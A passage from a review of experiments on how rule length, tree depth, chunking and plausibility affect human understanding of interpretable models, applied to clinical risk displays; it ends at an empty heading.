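Narayanan and colleagues (2018) reported a weight of −0.017 for the effect of the number of lines on accuracy in the medical questions. They describe the analysis as a logistic regression, in which weights refer to odds, but the standard error implied by their figures is too small for a logistic regression on 73 people's answers to 12 questions each. The weight is more likely a change in the share of correct answers, which would mean that accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points per line, or about 14 points between two lines and ten. That would be a substantial loss, although they summarize such variations as having little effect on accuracy.

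Differences in design may explain why the loss disappeared in 2019. Lage and colleagues made every input appear three times in the rule set, however many lines the set had. Narayanan and colleagues describe no such control for their length experiment, so their longer rule sets may also have had more lines that mentioned the alien's symptoms. The 2018 participants also did only consistency checks, whereas the 2019 figures combine three tasks.

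### Does flat accuracy refute the compounding of errors?

If small reading errors compound with length, accuracy should fall as rule sets grow. Suppose 80% of answers are correct with two lines, and each further line brings an independent 2% chance of a fatal slip. With ten lines, about 68% would be correct. The 2019 medical results are hard to reconcile with that. From the published weight and p-value, the plausible range for ten lines is roughly 77% to 88%. (This treats every answer as independent, though each person gave 18, so the true range may be somewhat different.)

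But adding a line to a rule set differs from adding a condition to a decision path. Each question in the 2019 experiments gave three facts about the alien, and participants needed all three whatever the length of the rule set. They therefore only had to scan past most of the added lines, and misreading one would often do no harm. On the 71-year-old woman's path, four of the six conditions must hold for the result to be "high risk", and a nurse who misreads any of the four can reach the wrong class.

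The experiment on cognitive chunks is a closer match, because participants had to work out every chunk to reach the answer. Accuracy again showed no detectable change, but the estimate is less precise. If 80% of answers were correct with one chunk, the plausible range for five chunks is about 71% to 83%. A 2% chance of a slip per additional chunk would lower accuracy to 74%, which is inside that range, so the result neither confirms nor rules out that errors compound.

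Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and set no time limit, so participants could take longer to answer accurately. In earlier pilot studies with time pressure, accuracy was much lower because people guessed as time ran out. The researchers expect that under a time limit, differences in response time would become differences in accuracy. A nurse with several patients waiting may work in conditions closer to the pilot studies than to the main experiments.

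In the main experiments of both rounds, the researchers did not vary the number of conditions on the input side of a rule, although that is the nearest equivalent of path length. They chose to vary output terms instead because participants could scan the inputs quickly for the relevant words but had to read the outputs in full. Scanning was easy because an alien either was or was not "coughing", and the screen highlighted the inputs in blue. A clinician reading "lactate above 2.0" has to find the value in the chart and compare it with the threshold. The 1.17 seconds per line therefore does not show how much time another condition would add at the bedside, where finding the value may take longer than reading the rule.

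### The cost of a new concept

Grouping conditions into chunks is the standard way to cope with limited memory. Lage and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind but that an item can be a larger unit. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Lage and colleagues therefore expected people to answer faster if the rules defined a recurring group of conditions once and then referred to it by name.

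In the medical version of the 2019 experiment, each additional chunk added about six seconds to response time. People answered 13 seconds faster when conditions were written into longer lines than when they were defined separately, and they rated the separate definitions as harder to use. Narayanan and colleagues had found the same pattern in response times a year earlier.

Each separate definition adds a line to the rule set, but the extra lines account for only part of the delay. The 2019 rule sets had one, three or five chunks, so separate definitions added three lines on average. At 1.17 seconds per line, they account for about 3.5 seconds of the 13-second delay. The rest may come from jumping between the definition and the rule that uses it. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than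 two short ones.

These chunks had unfamiliar meanings, such as "windy" for a coughing alien, so the experiments measured the burden of learning and looking up arbitrary definitions. A doctor already knows roughly what "signs of shock" covers and doesn't have to learn the term from the screen, so a familiar clinical concept like this could well save time. Lage and colleagues call for tests with more familiar concepts.

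But a doctor may misread a term because it is familiar. If a rule defines "signs of shock" as a systolic pressure below 100 together with a lactate above 2.0, she may apply her own broader idea of shock and never check the two thresholds. A display could avoid both problems by putting the definition on the same line as the term, as in "signs of shock (pressure below 100 and lactate above 2.0)". The alien experiments support that layout over a separate glossary, though none tested this exact form.

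Repetition seemed to matter less. In the medical version of the 2019 experiment, participants took 1.9 seconds longer for each repetition of an input in the rule set, a difference that could be due to chance. This is mildly encouraging for algorithms such as SER-DT, which use fewer distinct features by testing the same one repeatedly. But only 52 people remained in that experiment, and the data are compatible with a slowdown of about five seconds per repetition. The repeated inputs were also spread over different rules, whereas a tree can repeat a feature within one path.

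### Rule sets and ordered lists

In an ordered list, a rule applies only if all the rules above it have failed, but its text doesn't repeat their conditions. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, tested whether this matters with 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either an unordered rule set or an ordered list. Different algorithms had learned the two models from the same 150,743 patient records, covering six diseases. The students answered ten true-or-false questions, each of which described part of a patient's record and asked whether they could be "absolutely sure" of a certain diagnosis. In two further questions, they described in writing the patients with a given disease.

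| Result | Unordered set | Ordered list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers correct | 97% | 82% |
| Average time per true-or-false question | 28 s | 36 s |
| Written descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 s | 397 s |

In their descriptions, students who read the list often forgot that a rule applies only when the earlier ones don't, or used one disease to describe another, as in "not diagnosed with lung cancer, so probably depressed". Readers of the unordered set made simpler mistakes, such as describing only one of several rules for a disease or leaving out a condition. Leaving out a condition should become more common as rules get longer. The 397-second figure is uncertain because it covers only correct descriptions, of which there were about eight if half the students saw the list.

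The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because readers of the list also had more conditions to check per rule. The list's rules averaged 8.46 conditions when Lakkaraju and colleagues counted those of all earlier rules, compared with 3.17 for the set's rules. The list also omitted two rare blood cancers that the set covered. The students' difficulties could come from the unstated conditions implied by earlier rules, from the number of conditions, or from both.

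Lakkaraju and colleagues could have separated these explanations. To test their algorithm, they also ran it without the length penalty, which produced an unordered set with 6.88 conditions per rule instead of 3.17 and a slightly higher AUC (0.636 compared with 0.612). The students saw only the short-rule set and the list. Asking some of them questions about the longer-rule set as well would have measured the effect of rule length within one format.

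A decision path includes the tests that the patient does not meet as well as those the patient meets, so it avoids the main problem with an ordered list. If a hospital turns a tree into an ordered list to make each rule look shorter, it may hide conditions that the nurse still needs to check. With unordered sets, between 14% and 22% of cases across the paper's three datasets matched no rule or more than one, so a default label or a tie-break decided the prediction. A student who reads one matching rule and feels "absolutely sure" may have missed a second rule with a different diagnosis.

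### Experiments since 2024

Some later studies have varied length within a much smaller range and asked participants for their opinions. *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, by Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (early 2024), had 280 online participants rate explanations of credit-risk predictions that named one, two or three features. Over 80% of the ratings for two or three features were positive about understandability, compared with under 75% for a single feature. About 35% found one feature sufficiently detailed, 50% found two sufficient and 60% found three sufficient. People can evidently find an explanation too short, but the study did not test what participants had understood.

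In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants compared two explanations of why a program had scheduled meetings at certain times. They tended to favour an explanation that cited two people's preferences over one that cited three, and the tendency was much stronger when the alternative cited four. This result doesn't conflict with the credit study, where understandability peaked at two features, because participants never saw an explanation that cited only one preference.

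Research on image recognition has produced a larger number. According to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people were most accurate when explanations had at most eight concepts, and that most preferred fewer than 16. The 2026 paper uses eight as a benchmark for its own explanations. Eight may be reasonable for visual concepts, but it is not a safe limit for decision paths, because a nurse has to compare each threshold with a chart rather than recognise a concept in a picture.

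*Rules or Weights?* (2026) tested how well participants could predict a model's output for wines and mushrooms, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes without it. The complexity of the explanations had no significant effect, and the researchers left it out of their further analysis. Participants who had learned from rules did significantly better when they could see the rules than when they had to remember them. This supports keeping a path on the screen while a clinician checks it, and suggests that a clinician who read the path at the start of a shift may not be able to reconstruct it later.

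The most useful form of simplicity may also depend on the data. Lage's *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* describes a method that involves people in training and selects models partly by how well people can use them. The results tended to favour different measures of simplicity on different datasets. Minimising the number of conditions may therefore be the wrong goal for a particular clinical task.

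*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* tested clinicians, but varied the format of explanations rather than their length. In a simulated exercise, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease with the help of a conversational system. The format was associated with how long they took and how much mental effort they reported. They rated decision trees as the least demanding and flowcharts as the most. The researchers detected no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy, though 22 participants could easily be too few to detect a moderate one. The 2019 alien experiments also found differences in time and effort rather than in correct answers.

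## Experiments on the depth and size of decision trees

In the alien experiments, participants could skim most of the added lines. A reader can't skip a condition in a decision tree, because each answer determines which condition comes next. Experiments with trees are therefore closer to a nurse's task of following one patient's path. They can also distinguish the size of the whole tree from the number of conditions someone must read to answer a given question.

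### Question depth and tree size

Piltaver and colleagues surveyed 69 people online from a research institute in Slovenia and a university informatics department in Croatia. Of the 52 who finished all 98 questions, 19 had doctorates in data mining, 26 were students who had taken at least an introductory course in it, and 7 were other computing specialists.

The trees sorted 101 animals into seven classes, such as birds and amphibians, mostly by yes-or-no features such as whether the animal has feathers. The researchers chose animals because all respondents would know the subject. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and two to four branches per test. Question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer the question, ranged from one to seven.

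| Task | What respondents did | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Worked out an animal's class | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | Said which features would have to change for a different class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | Checked a statement about a class against the tree | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | Found the unusual feature of a few animals in a class | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

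*Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, a paper by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues on the survey's design, gives medical examples of the tasks. In a "discover" question, a tree might show that people with healthy habits rarely get cancer unless they have had it before, and the respondent would have to find that exception.

Question depth mattered most in the experiments by Piltaver and colleagues, who compared questions that differed by one step in depth while the number of leaves and branches stayed the same. In the classify task, respondents took significantly longer on the deeper question in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated it significantly harder in 16. They also took longer on deeper questions in the explain task, but some of that extra time was spent clicking, because the task required one click per level.

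More leaves slowed people down only when the question wasn't trivial. If the first test classifies an animal, the reader can ignore the rest of the tree, as a nurse can for the man who breathes 18 times a minute. The number of leaves mattered more in the validate and discover tasks, which require reading several branches.

The depth of the whole tree had little effect by itself. Respondents compared two trees with nine leaves each, one of depth 2 and one of depth 4, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.15, close to no preference. When respondents rated 11 whole trees, their ratings correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves and at 0.57 with depth. This supports using the number of leaves to judge a tree as a whole.

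Piltaver and colleagues also proposed a measure that takes individual paths into account:

*c* = Σ *w*ₗ*d*ₗ,

where *d*ₗ is the depth of leaf *l* and *w*ₗ is a weight that the developer chooses. If the weights are the shares of patients at each leaf, *c* is the average path length. That average hardly changed when the invented tree lost its temperature test. If the high-risk leaves have a weight of five and the others a weight of one, *c* falls from 75 to 40, partly because there is one leaf fewer. With equal weights, the measure matched respondents' ratings less well than a simple count of leaves did (0.74 compared with 0.97). Its advantage is that a developer can give priority to the paths that clinicians most need to check.

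### Why correct answers hardly changed

Question depth had no effect on the share of correct answers in the classify task. In the other three tasks, correctness fell consistently as depth increased, but not significantly. Respondents gave only about 50 wrong answers to the 30 classify questions, fewer than two per question, so the survey could hardly have detected a moderate effect. Still, 97.6% of classify answers were correct. A 2% error rate per condition would give 94% for three conditions, so these respondents probably misread fewer than 2% of conditions when they took facts such as "feathers: yes" from a short table.

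Training made a larger difference in the harder tasks. Experts answered 96% of the explain questions correctly and students 83%, compared with 89% and 64% in the discover task. Most doctors and nurses have no training in decision trees, so they would probably score lower than the experts, at least until they have had some practice.

Statements containing "not" also took longer to check and led to more mistakes, and this effect was larger than that of additional depth, leaves or branches. A path to low risk can easily contain several negations, such as "lactate not above 2.0". Rewriting this as "lactate 2.0 or below" doesn't change the rule and might help a reader more than removing a condition would, though the survey tested negation in the questions rather than in the trees.

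### Beginners, larger models and tables

Accuracy did fall in an earlier experiment with less experienced readers. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, trees with two branches per test, ordinary rules and oblique rules, which test a combination of features, such as "age plus ten times lactate above 95". The participants were business students who had never used any of these formats, and according to *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), the tasks concerned credit scoring.

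The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. According to Piltaver and colleagues' summary of the results, the students answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently when the models were larger. Logical questions, such as whether a statement agreed with the model, were considerably harder than classifying a case.

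Participants' inexperience may explain why accuracy fell in the 2011 experiment but not detectably in the animal survey. The 2011 models may also have been harder. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes them as including rules with more than seven levels, while the maximum question depth in the animal survey was seven. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) counts both experiments as evidence that larger models are harder to interpret, but also cites studies in which people preferred larger models.

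Decision tables did significantly better than the other formats on accuracy, speed and confidence, and the students found them easiest to use. The advantage was for "single-hit" tables, in which every case matches exactly one entry. But *Visualizing Rule Sets* cites one study in which trees worked better than a hierarchical table for following investment strategies, and another in which structured text beat both trees and tables when people had to find specific conditions. The best format seems to depend on the question. These comparisons tested whole models, so they don't show whether a nurse would read a single path faster as a table than as a list.

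### Why deeper trees earned more trust

An experiment at Cardiff University seems to contradict these results. In *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022; not the group that developed the cascade of small trees) asked 57 psychology undergraduates to predict which of two regions a wine came from. The students saw seven measurements for each wine, such as alcohol and colour intensity, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that an AI used these measurements to make nearly perfect predictions, and asked them to do as well as the AI.

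One group of students had no explanation, and the other groups had a surrogate tree with one, two or three levels. Roughly 15 students used each tree. Everyone classified 60 wines with feedback and 60 without. The students who had trees then did another round without them.

The students with the three-level tree took about three times as long as those with the one-level tree. All three tree groups were about equally accurate, and clearly more accurate than the group without a tree. But the deeper the tree, the higher the students rated their understanding and their trust in both the tree and the AI.

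The times agree with the earlier experiments, so only the opinions conflict. Higher fidelity is one possible explanation. In the animal survey, the tree was the entire classifier, so a smaller tree still showed all of it. In Cardiff, the tree approximated another model, and a deeper tree could reproduce more of that model's behaviour, so the students may have been right to trust it more. However, the researchers varied fidelity by changing depth, so fidelity and length always increased together.

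Other details suggest that the students were responding at least partly to how complete the tree looked. They gave their first ratings before they had classified any wines, and their trust didn't change systematically after that. If they had learned from feedback that the shallow trees were unfaithful, their trust in those trees should have dropped. The deeper trees didn't help them classify more wines correctly either, though accuracy may have been too high to show a difference. The students also knew that the AI used seven measurements, so a tree with a single test was bound to look incomplete.

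The understanding score was also higher for deeper trees. It averaged seven ratings, including how accurate, complete and detailed the explanation was. A three-level tree is more detailed than a one-level tree, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean that students understood more. The researchers could have separated the effect of length from that of fidelity by adding redundant conditions to the one-level tree without changing its predictions. If trust had still risen, fidelity could not have been the reason.

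The experiment suggests that giving clinicians a very short surrogate tree is risky. Suppose a hospital explains a neural network's predictions with the single test "lactate above 2.0, so high risk", which agrees with the network for 80% of patients. A nurse can check it at a glance, but it contradicts the prediction on the screen for 20 of every 100 patients. A four-condition tree with 95% fidelity would take longer to read but would contradict the prediction for only five of every 100.

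The nurse would be right to distrust the one-condition tree, but she might distrust the network too. In Cardiff, participants generally trusted the same AI less with a one- or two-level tree than with no tree. Ratings of the AI and the tree correlated at 0.46 before training and 0.74 at the end. Zhang and colleagues did not report a significance test for the comparison with the group that had no tree, so the lower trust is only a warning sign. If the tree itself makes the predictions, removing redundant conditions from the display carries no such risk, because the shorter path still guarantees the same class.

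### One path or the whole tree

The Cardiff students read about wine, but in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) showed lay readers explanations of predictions about coronary heart disease. They recruited 50 people online and excluded one for low effort. More than 80% were aged 30 or under, so most were much younger than the patients in the examples.

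The path version listed the conditions on one patient's path in a sentence. The whole-tree version listed every rule that led to high risk and stated which one applied to the patient. Each participant saw an easy and a hard example of each version. The easy trees had six leaves, and the hard ones had nine or ten. They also saw an attribution explanation, which was always the first of the five explanations.

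Before and after reading each explanation, participants selected the features they thought influenced the prediction. The error was the share of all features that they wrongly selected or wrongly left out after reading the explanation.

| Explanation | Error | Rated understandability (0 to 1) | Rated wordiness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path, easy | 7% | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Path, hard | 13% | 0.67 | 0.23 |
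| Whole tree, easy | 19% | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Whole tree, hard | 30% | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Attribution | 12% | 0.66 | 0.16 |

Participants made significantly more errors with whole trees than with paths, and with hard examples than with easy ones. Their ratings of understandability didn't differ significantly in either comparison. When the researchers sorted participants by their responses, 38 of the 49 fell into groups that rated the whole tree as more understandable, although those groups also made more errors with it. A hospital that chose between the two displays by asking readers whether they understood them would have missed the difference in errors.

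The size of the difference is harder to interpret. Readers of the whole tree had more features to find, because the correct selection was every feature in the tree rather than only those on one path. The hard examples were also difficult because they included findings that seemed to contradict the prediction, introduced by "even if", and about half of the participants or more omitted those features. The increase from 7% to 13% is weak evidence about length, since the trees had a fixed depth of four and readers of the path version never saw the other leaves.

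Some of these "errors" may have been reasonable. In the paper's worked example, a man is at high risk because his weight is unhealthy and he drinks more than a certain amount, "even if" he isn't a heavy smoker and his cholesterol isn't high. In that tree, heavy smoking or high cholesterol would also have led to high risk, so his weight and drinking are a sufficient reason, and his smoking and cholesterol are redundant. A reader who concluded that smoking and cholesterol didn't affect his result would be correct but would be marked as making two mistakes. If the examples in the survey had the same structure, readers were penalised for simplifying the path correctly.

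The most common mistake was choosing the wrong cholesterol measurement from several. Clinicians who know the difference between total and HDL cholesterol should rarely do this, so lay error rates probably overstate how often doctors and nurses would make the mistake. "Even if" conditions could cause trouble for clinicians too, because clinical knowledge makes a reassuring finding on a high-risk path more surprising.

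### What readers infer from a shortened path

An explanation can mislead readers even when everything in it is true. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 adults in Britain, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw explanations of a model that predicted the risk of chronic disease. The model was a decision tree for about half of them and a logistic regression for the rest.

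Each participant saw four types of explanation: the model itself, a ranking of features by importance, a chart of how two features affected one person's result, and a counterfactual statement about what would have changed the result. For each type, they judged one claim that could be decided from the explanation and one that could not. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and "cannot infer" was always correct for the second kind of claim.

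Participants were much better at judging settled claims than at recognising open ones, for which the correct answer was "cannot infer". They got 85% of the settled claims right for the chart and 68% for the ranking. They recognised open claims most often for the counterfactual statement, but even then only 39% of the time. On average, they chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, though it was correct four times. For the ranking and for the model itself, participants who wrongly judged an open claim were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

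People who saw a chart or counterfactual statement with two features tended to conclude that those features were the most important. A shortened path could lead readers to the same conclusion. For the 60-year-old man with a systolic pressure of 110, a display could correctly give only the sufficient reason, "Low risk, because the pressure is not below 100."

The tree classifies everyone aged 65 or under as low risk, so he would remain low risk even if his pressure fell to 90. A nurse might wrongly conclude from the sentence that he would become high risk, but a sufficient reason does not determine the prediction when its conditions no longer hold. She might also conclude that his other values are normal or that the model ignores them, and neither follows from the sentence.

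Showing the full path can also mislead readers. Participants who saw the decision tree tended to assume that the feature at the root was the most important, which it may not be. They were also significantly worse than those who saw the logistic regression at recognising what their explanations did not settle. When the explanation was the model itself, only about half of the answers about claims it did settle were correct, with almost no difference between the two models. Respondents in the animal survey classified almost every case correctly, but most had training, so their results don't show that beginners can read a small tree.

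Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to over-interpret. Their evidence is limited, because each of the four types of explanation came with different open claims, and some claims may have been more tempting to accept. They also did not vary the length of the explanations. Their suggestion to state an explanation's limits is still easy to try. For the 60-year-old man, the display could add "A lower pressure would not necessarily change this result", with a link to the full path.

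### Where the experiments agree

Readers took longer with deeper or larger trees in all three experiments that compared their times, whether they were business students, psychology students or data-mining researchers. This fits the slower responses to longer rule sets. The evidence on accuracy is less consistent. In the 2011 study, beginners made more mistakes with larger models, but the animal and wine tasks were too easy to show much difference. Opinions depended on what people were judging. Most respondents in the animal survey preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10, while the Cardiff students trusted a three-level surrogate more than a one-level one.

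None of these studies examined clinicians as a group. Piltaver and colleagues called for tests in fields that rely heavily on numbers, such as medicine, but the two later studies on medical topics used lay readers. Participants also saw the relevant values on screen and didn't have to look for them in a patient's record. A doctor might find a six-condition path easier to follow because the conditions fit a familiar pattern, or she might skip the ones she expects to be true. The over-interpretation study used only cases that the models had classified correctly, so it could not test whether participants would notice a wrong prediction.

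## Judgements of which rules are believable

A longer rule can be harder to follow but easier to believe, which makes it less surprising that the Cardiff students trusted deeper trees more.

### Understanding a rule and accepting it

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. They call one model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. A forecast that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is comprehensible, but nobody would believe it.

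That forecast fails because it contradicts what people know about the weather. Agreement with existing knowledge is called *justifiability*, and *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, 2011) proposed a way to measure it separately from accuracy and comprehensibility. But a rule can contradict nothing people know and still fail to convince them. Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss a rule that predicts a high quality of living for cities with at least one record made there and at least 22 companies. People rated the rule poorly, even though both conditions could well go with prosperity.

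Length matters here because short rules tend to distinguish a class from others, while long rules tend to describe it. For example, "it has a trunk" is enough to distinguish an elephant from all other animals, while "large, heavy and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk" describes one. Two rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms differ in the same way. The first has one condition, a foul odour, and fits 2,160 poisonous mushrooms in the data. The second has five conditions (a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, one ring and a silky stalk above it) and fits 2,192. Neither rule fits any edible mushrooms.

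On these data the two rules are about equally good, and the short one is quicker to check. But Fürnkranz and colleagues find longer rules of this kind more convincing because they don't depend on a single property. Some readers will disagree, since a foul smell seems an excellent reason not to eat something. Settling the disagreement requires asking people which rules they find more convincing.

### Where people preferred longer rules

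Fürnkranz and colleagues ran five experiments in which 390 paid online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada gave nearly 3,000 judgements. In the main experiment, workers saw a short and a long rule side by side and rated which was more plausible on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The instructions defined "plausible" as seeming reasonable or likely to be true. Both rules in a pair usually fitted a similar number of cases and were correct about equally often, but the workers did not see these figures.

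The rules covered four subjects, which the researchers chose so that workers would understand them without being able to tell which rules were correct. The correlation in the table ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgements | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
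| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

The preference for longer rules was statistically significant for cities and mushrooms. Length made no detectable difference for traffic and films. Workers did not favour shorter rules on any subject, which counts against the assumption that a shorter rule is automatically a better explanation.

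The positive results are less secure than the correlations suggest. The analysis treated every judgement as independent evidence, although many came from the same person and all 250 mushroom judgements concerned just ten pairs of rules. The rules in a pair also differed in content. In one pair, the short rule called a mushroom edible if it smelled of anise, while the long rule listed broad gills, a smooth stalk, one ring and brown spores. Someone who chose the long rule may have doubted that anise was a good sign, rather than preferred a rule with more conditions. Fürnkranz and colleagues recommend repeating the work in other domains and regret the absence of experts. No repeat with clinicians seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

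### Why longer rules were convincing

One explanation is the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% of participants chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The extra detail makes the description fit Linda better but also makes it less probable.

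The parallel with rules is imperfect. The rule "If she has a fast respiratory rate and a high lactate, she is at high risk" means that patients with both findings are at high risk, not that some unknown patient has both. An extra condition can make such a rule more or less accurate, so preferring the longer rule is not in itself a logical error. In these experiments, however, there was little basis for preferring it, because the paired rules were about equally reliable.

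Readers may also misunderstand "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party means everyone who is either a friend or a colleague. If people read a rule this way, each extra condition seems to make the rule cover more cases, when it actually covers fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this by adding quiz questions in which one of the two rules had conditions that could not all be true at once. Workers had to recognise that this rule was useless before they could continue.

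With the stricter quiz, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (the correlation fell from 0.20 to −0.03) but persisted for mushrooms (it fell from 0.37 to 0.28). The share of people who failed the quiz also rose, from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the remaining workers may have been more careful in general. Many people failed even though the rules already stated that the conditions had to hold "simultaneously". Clinicians might do better with thresholds such as "lactate above 2.0 and pressure below 100", since "and" is less ambiguous between whole statements than between categories, but a display still needs more than the word "and" to show that both conditions must hold.

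Another experiment showed participants how often each rule was right and how many cases it applied to. In one pair, the short rule predicted that English-language films would get bad ratings, which was true of 518 out of 995 films, or 52%. The longer rule added the condition that the film came out in 2010, and was right for 29 out of 55, or 53%. By the usual calculation, the longer rule's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 40% to 66%, so the one-point difference is too small to show that it is more accurate.

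Workers who saw this information tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of cases had no detectable influence. This is a particular problem for long decision paths. Each condition divides the past patients into smaller groups, so the percentages at the end of a long path are often based on few people and may look more impressive than those from a shorter path just by chance.

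The content of the conditions mattered at least as much as their number. Other workers rated how relevant individual conditions or properties were to the prediction. For cities, plausibility had a correlation of 0.31 with the relevance of a rule's most relevant condition and 0.20 with the rule's length. For mushrooms, plausibility correlated positively with the relevance of the most relevant property (0.27) but slightly negatively with the average relevance of all the properties (−0.11). One condition that looks important can apparently make a rule plausible even if several others look unimportant. A longer rule has more chances to include such a condition, which could explain part of its appeal.

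Adding conditions doesn't always make a rule more believable, though. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite an experiment on forensic evidence in which people who received weak evidence of guilt became less convinced that the accused was guilty. A doctor might likewise find a high-risk rule less convincing if it includes "temperature above 37.2", and suspect that there was no stronger evidence. Conditions that seem unrelated can also reduce trust. In earlier work by Paulheim, people found a rule more plausible when it combined a city being a European capital of culture with having many book publishers than when the second condition concerned airlines.

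### Readers who know the subject

Crowd workers had to judge the mushroom rules by common sense, but doctors can compare a rule about lactate with what they know, which may change how they react to its length. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), whose study Fürnkranz and colleagues summarise, asked 100 students to compare models from several tree and rule programs. The students considered the larger models more understandable for data on labour agreements, which they probably knew something about, but preferred the smaller ones for data on contact lenses, which they probably knew little about.

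Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps help readers who know the subject and burden those who don't. If so, clinicians would tolerate long paths better than the lay readers in most experiments. But two datasets can differ in many ways besides familiarity. The students also gave opinions about understandability without being tested on what they understood, so their answers may have been closer to judgements of plausibility.

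Doctors themselves complained about short rules more than thirty years ago. In work that Kononenko published in 1993, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. They preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, a model that treats every finding as a separate piece of evidence and adds the pieces up. In one common form, the contribution of a finding is

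log₂(risk among patients with the finding ÷ risk among all patients).

Suppose 10% of all ward patients deteriorate, but 20% of those with a lactate above 2.0 do. A high lactate then contributes log₂(20/10) = 1 point towards high risk. If 5% of patients with a systolic pressure of 100 or more deteriorate, a normal pressure contributes one point against high risk. For the 71-year-old man who breathes fast but has a pressure of 110, such a display would list his respiratory rate and lactate on one side and his pressure on the other, whereas his sufficient reason includes only the pressure.

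The physicians' preference does not show that they would have liked longer decision paths. The naive Bayes display also gave each finding a weight and separated the evidence for a diagnosis from the evidence against it, and the model was often at least as accurate as a tree. Any of these differences could explain the preference. The judgement is also old, and clinicians in 2026 have said they prefer short lists.

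One compromise is to keep the rule short and list further facts beside it. Gamberger and Lavrač tried this in 2003 with "supporting factors", features that the rule does not use but that differ markedly between patients with and without the disease. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, medical experts found the rules more plausible with these factors. The factors give the doctor more information without excluding any patient from the rule.

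### Conditions that contradict medical knowledge

Medical readers may welcome additional findings in a rule, but a single condition that supports the wrong conclusion can make the rule unacceptable to them. *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997) reports many such conditions in models trained to recognise early dementia from patients' age, sex, education and answers to two short memory and thinking tests. One learned rule classified a patient as normal if she had more than five years of education, did not know the date and did not know the name of a nearby street.

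A computer or a nurse can follow this rule as easily as any other, but no neurologist would accept it, because not knowing the date is supposed to be a sign of impairment. Pazzani and colleagues therefore added a *monotonicity constraint*, which allowed the program to use each feature in only one direction, so more mistakes could count towards impairment but never against it.

They compared the two versions on 50 random splits of the data, each with 210 patients for training and 105 for testing. Accuracy was about the same, at 90.6% without the constraints and 90.7% with them. Without constraints, a list of rules contained 4.65 conditions on average, of which 2.13 pointed the wrong way. With constraints, the list was only slightly shorter, at 4.30 conditions, and none pointed the wrong way.

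Longer lists had a larger share of conditions that contradicted medical expectations. Before the program simplified its rules, the lists averaged 18.63 conditions, and 12.13 of them (about 65%) did so, compared with 46% in the simplified lists. The program chooses each later condition using only the patients who met the earlier ones, so the sample shrinks and coincidences become more likely. Clinicians should therefore expect the strangest conditions near the end of a long path, where a few patients who guess the date correctly, or whose doctors misdiagnosed them, can determine whether a condition counts for or against a diagnosis.

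Four years later, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle trained rules with and without constraints for dementia screening and for assessing the risk of intellectual disability. In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, they asked experts how willing they would be to use each rule in practice. On average, the experts were more willing to use the rules with constraints, which were at least as accurate as the others.

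This result concerns the direction of the conditions, not their number. It also doesn't show whether the experts could detect errors, because they judged rules in general. Still, their objections had some basis in the data, since accuracy fell to 88.1% when Pazzani and colleagues deliberately reversed all the constraints, so that more mistakes counted as a sign of health. Pazzani and colleagues also acknowledge that a surprising condition could lead to a new insight if accurate predictions required it, so a developer who removes every surprising condition in advance may miss such an insight.

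### Two rules for the same patient

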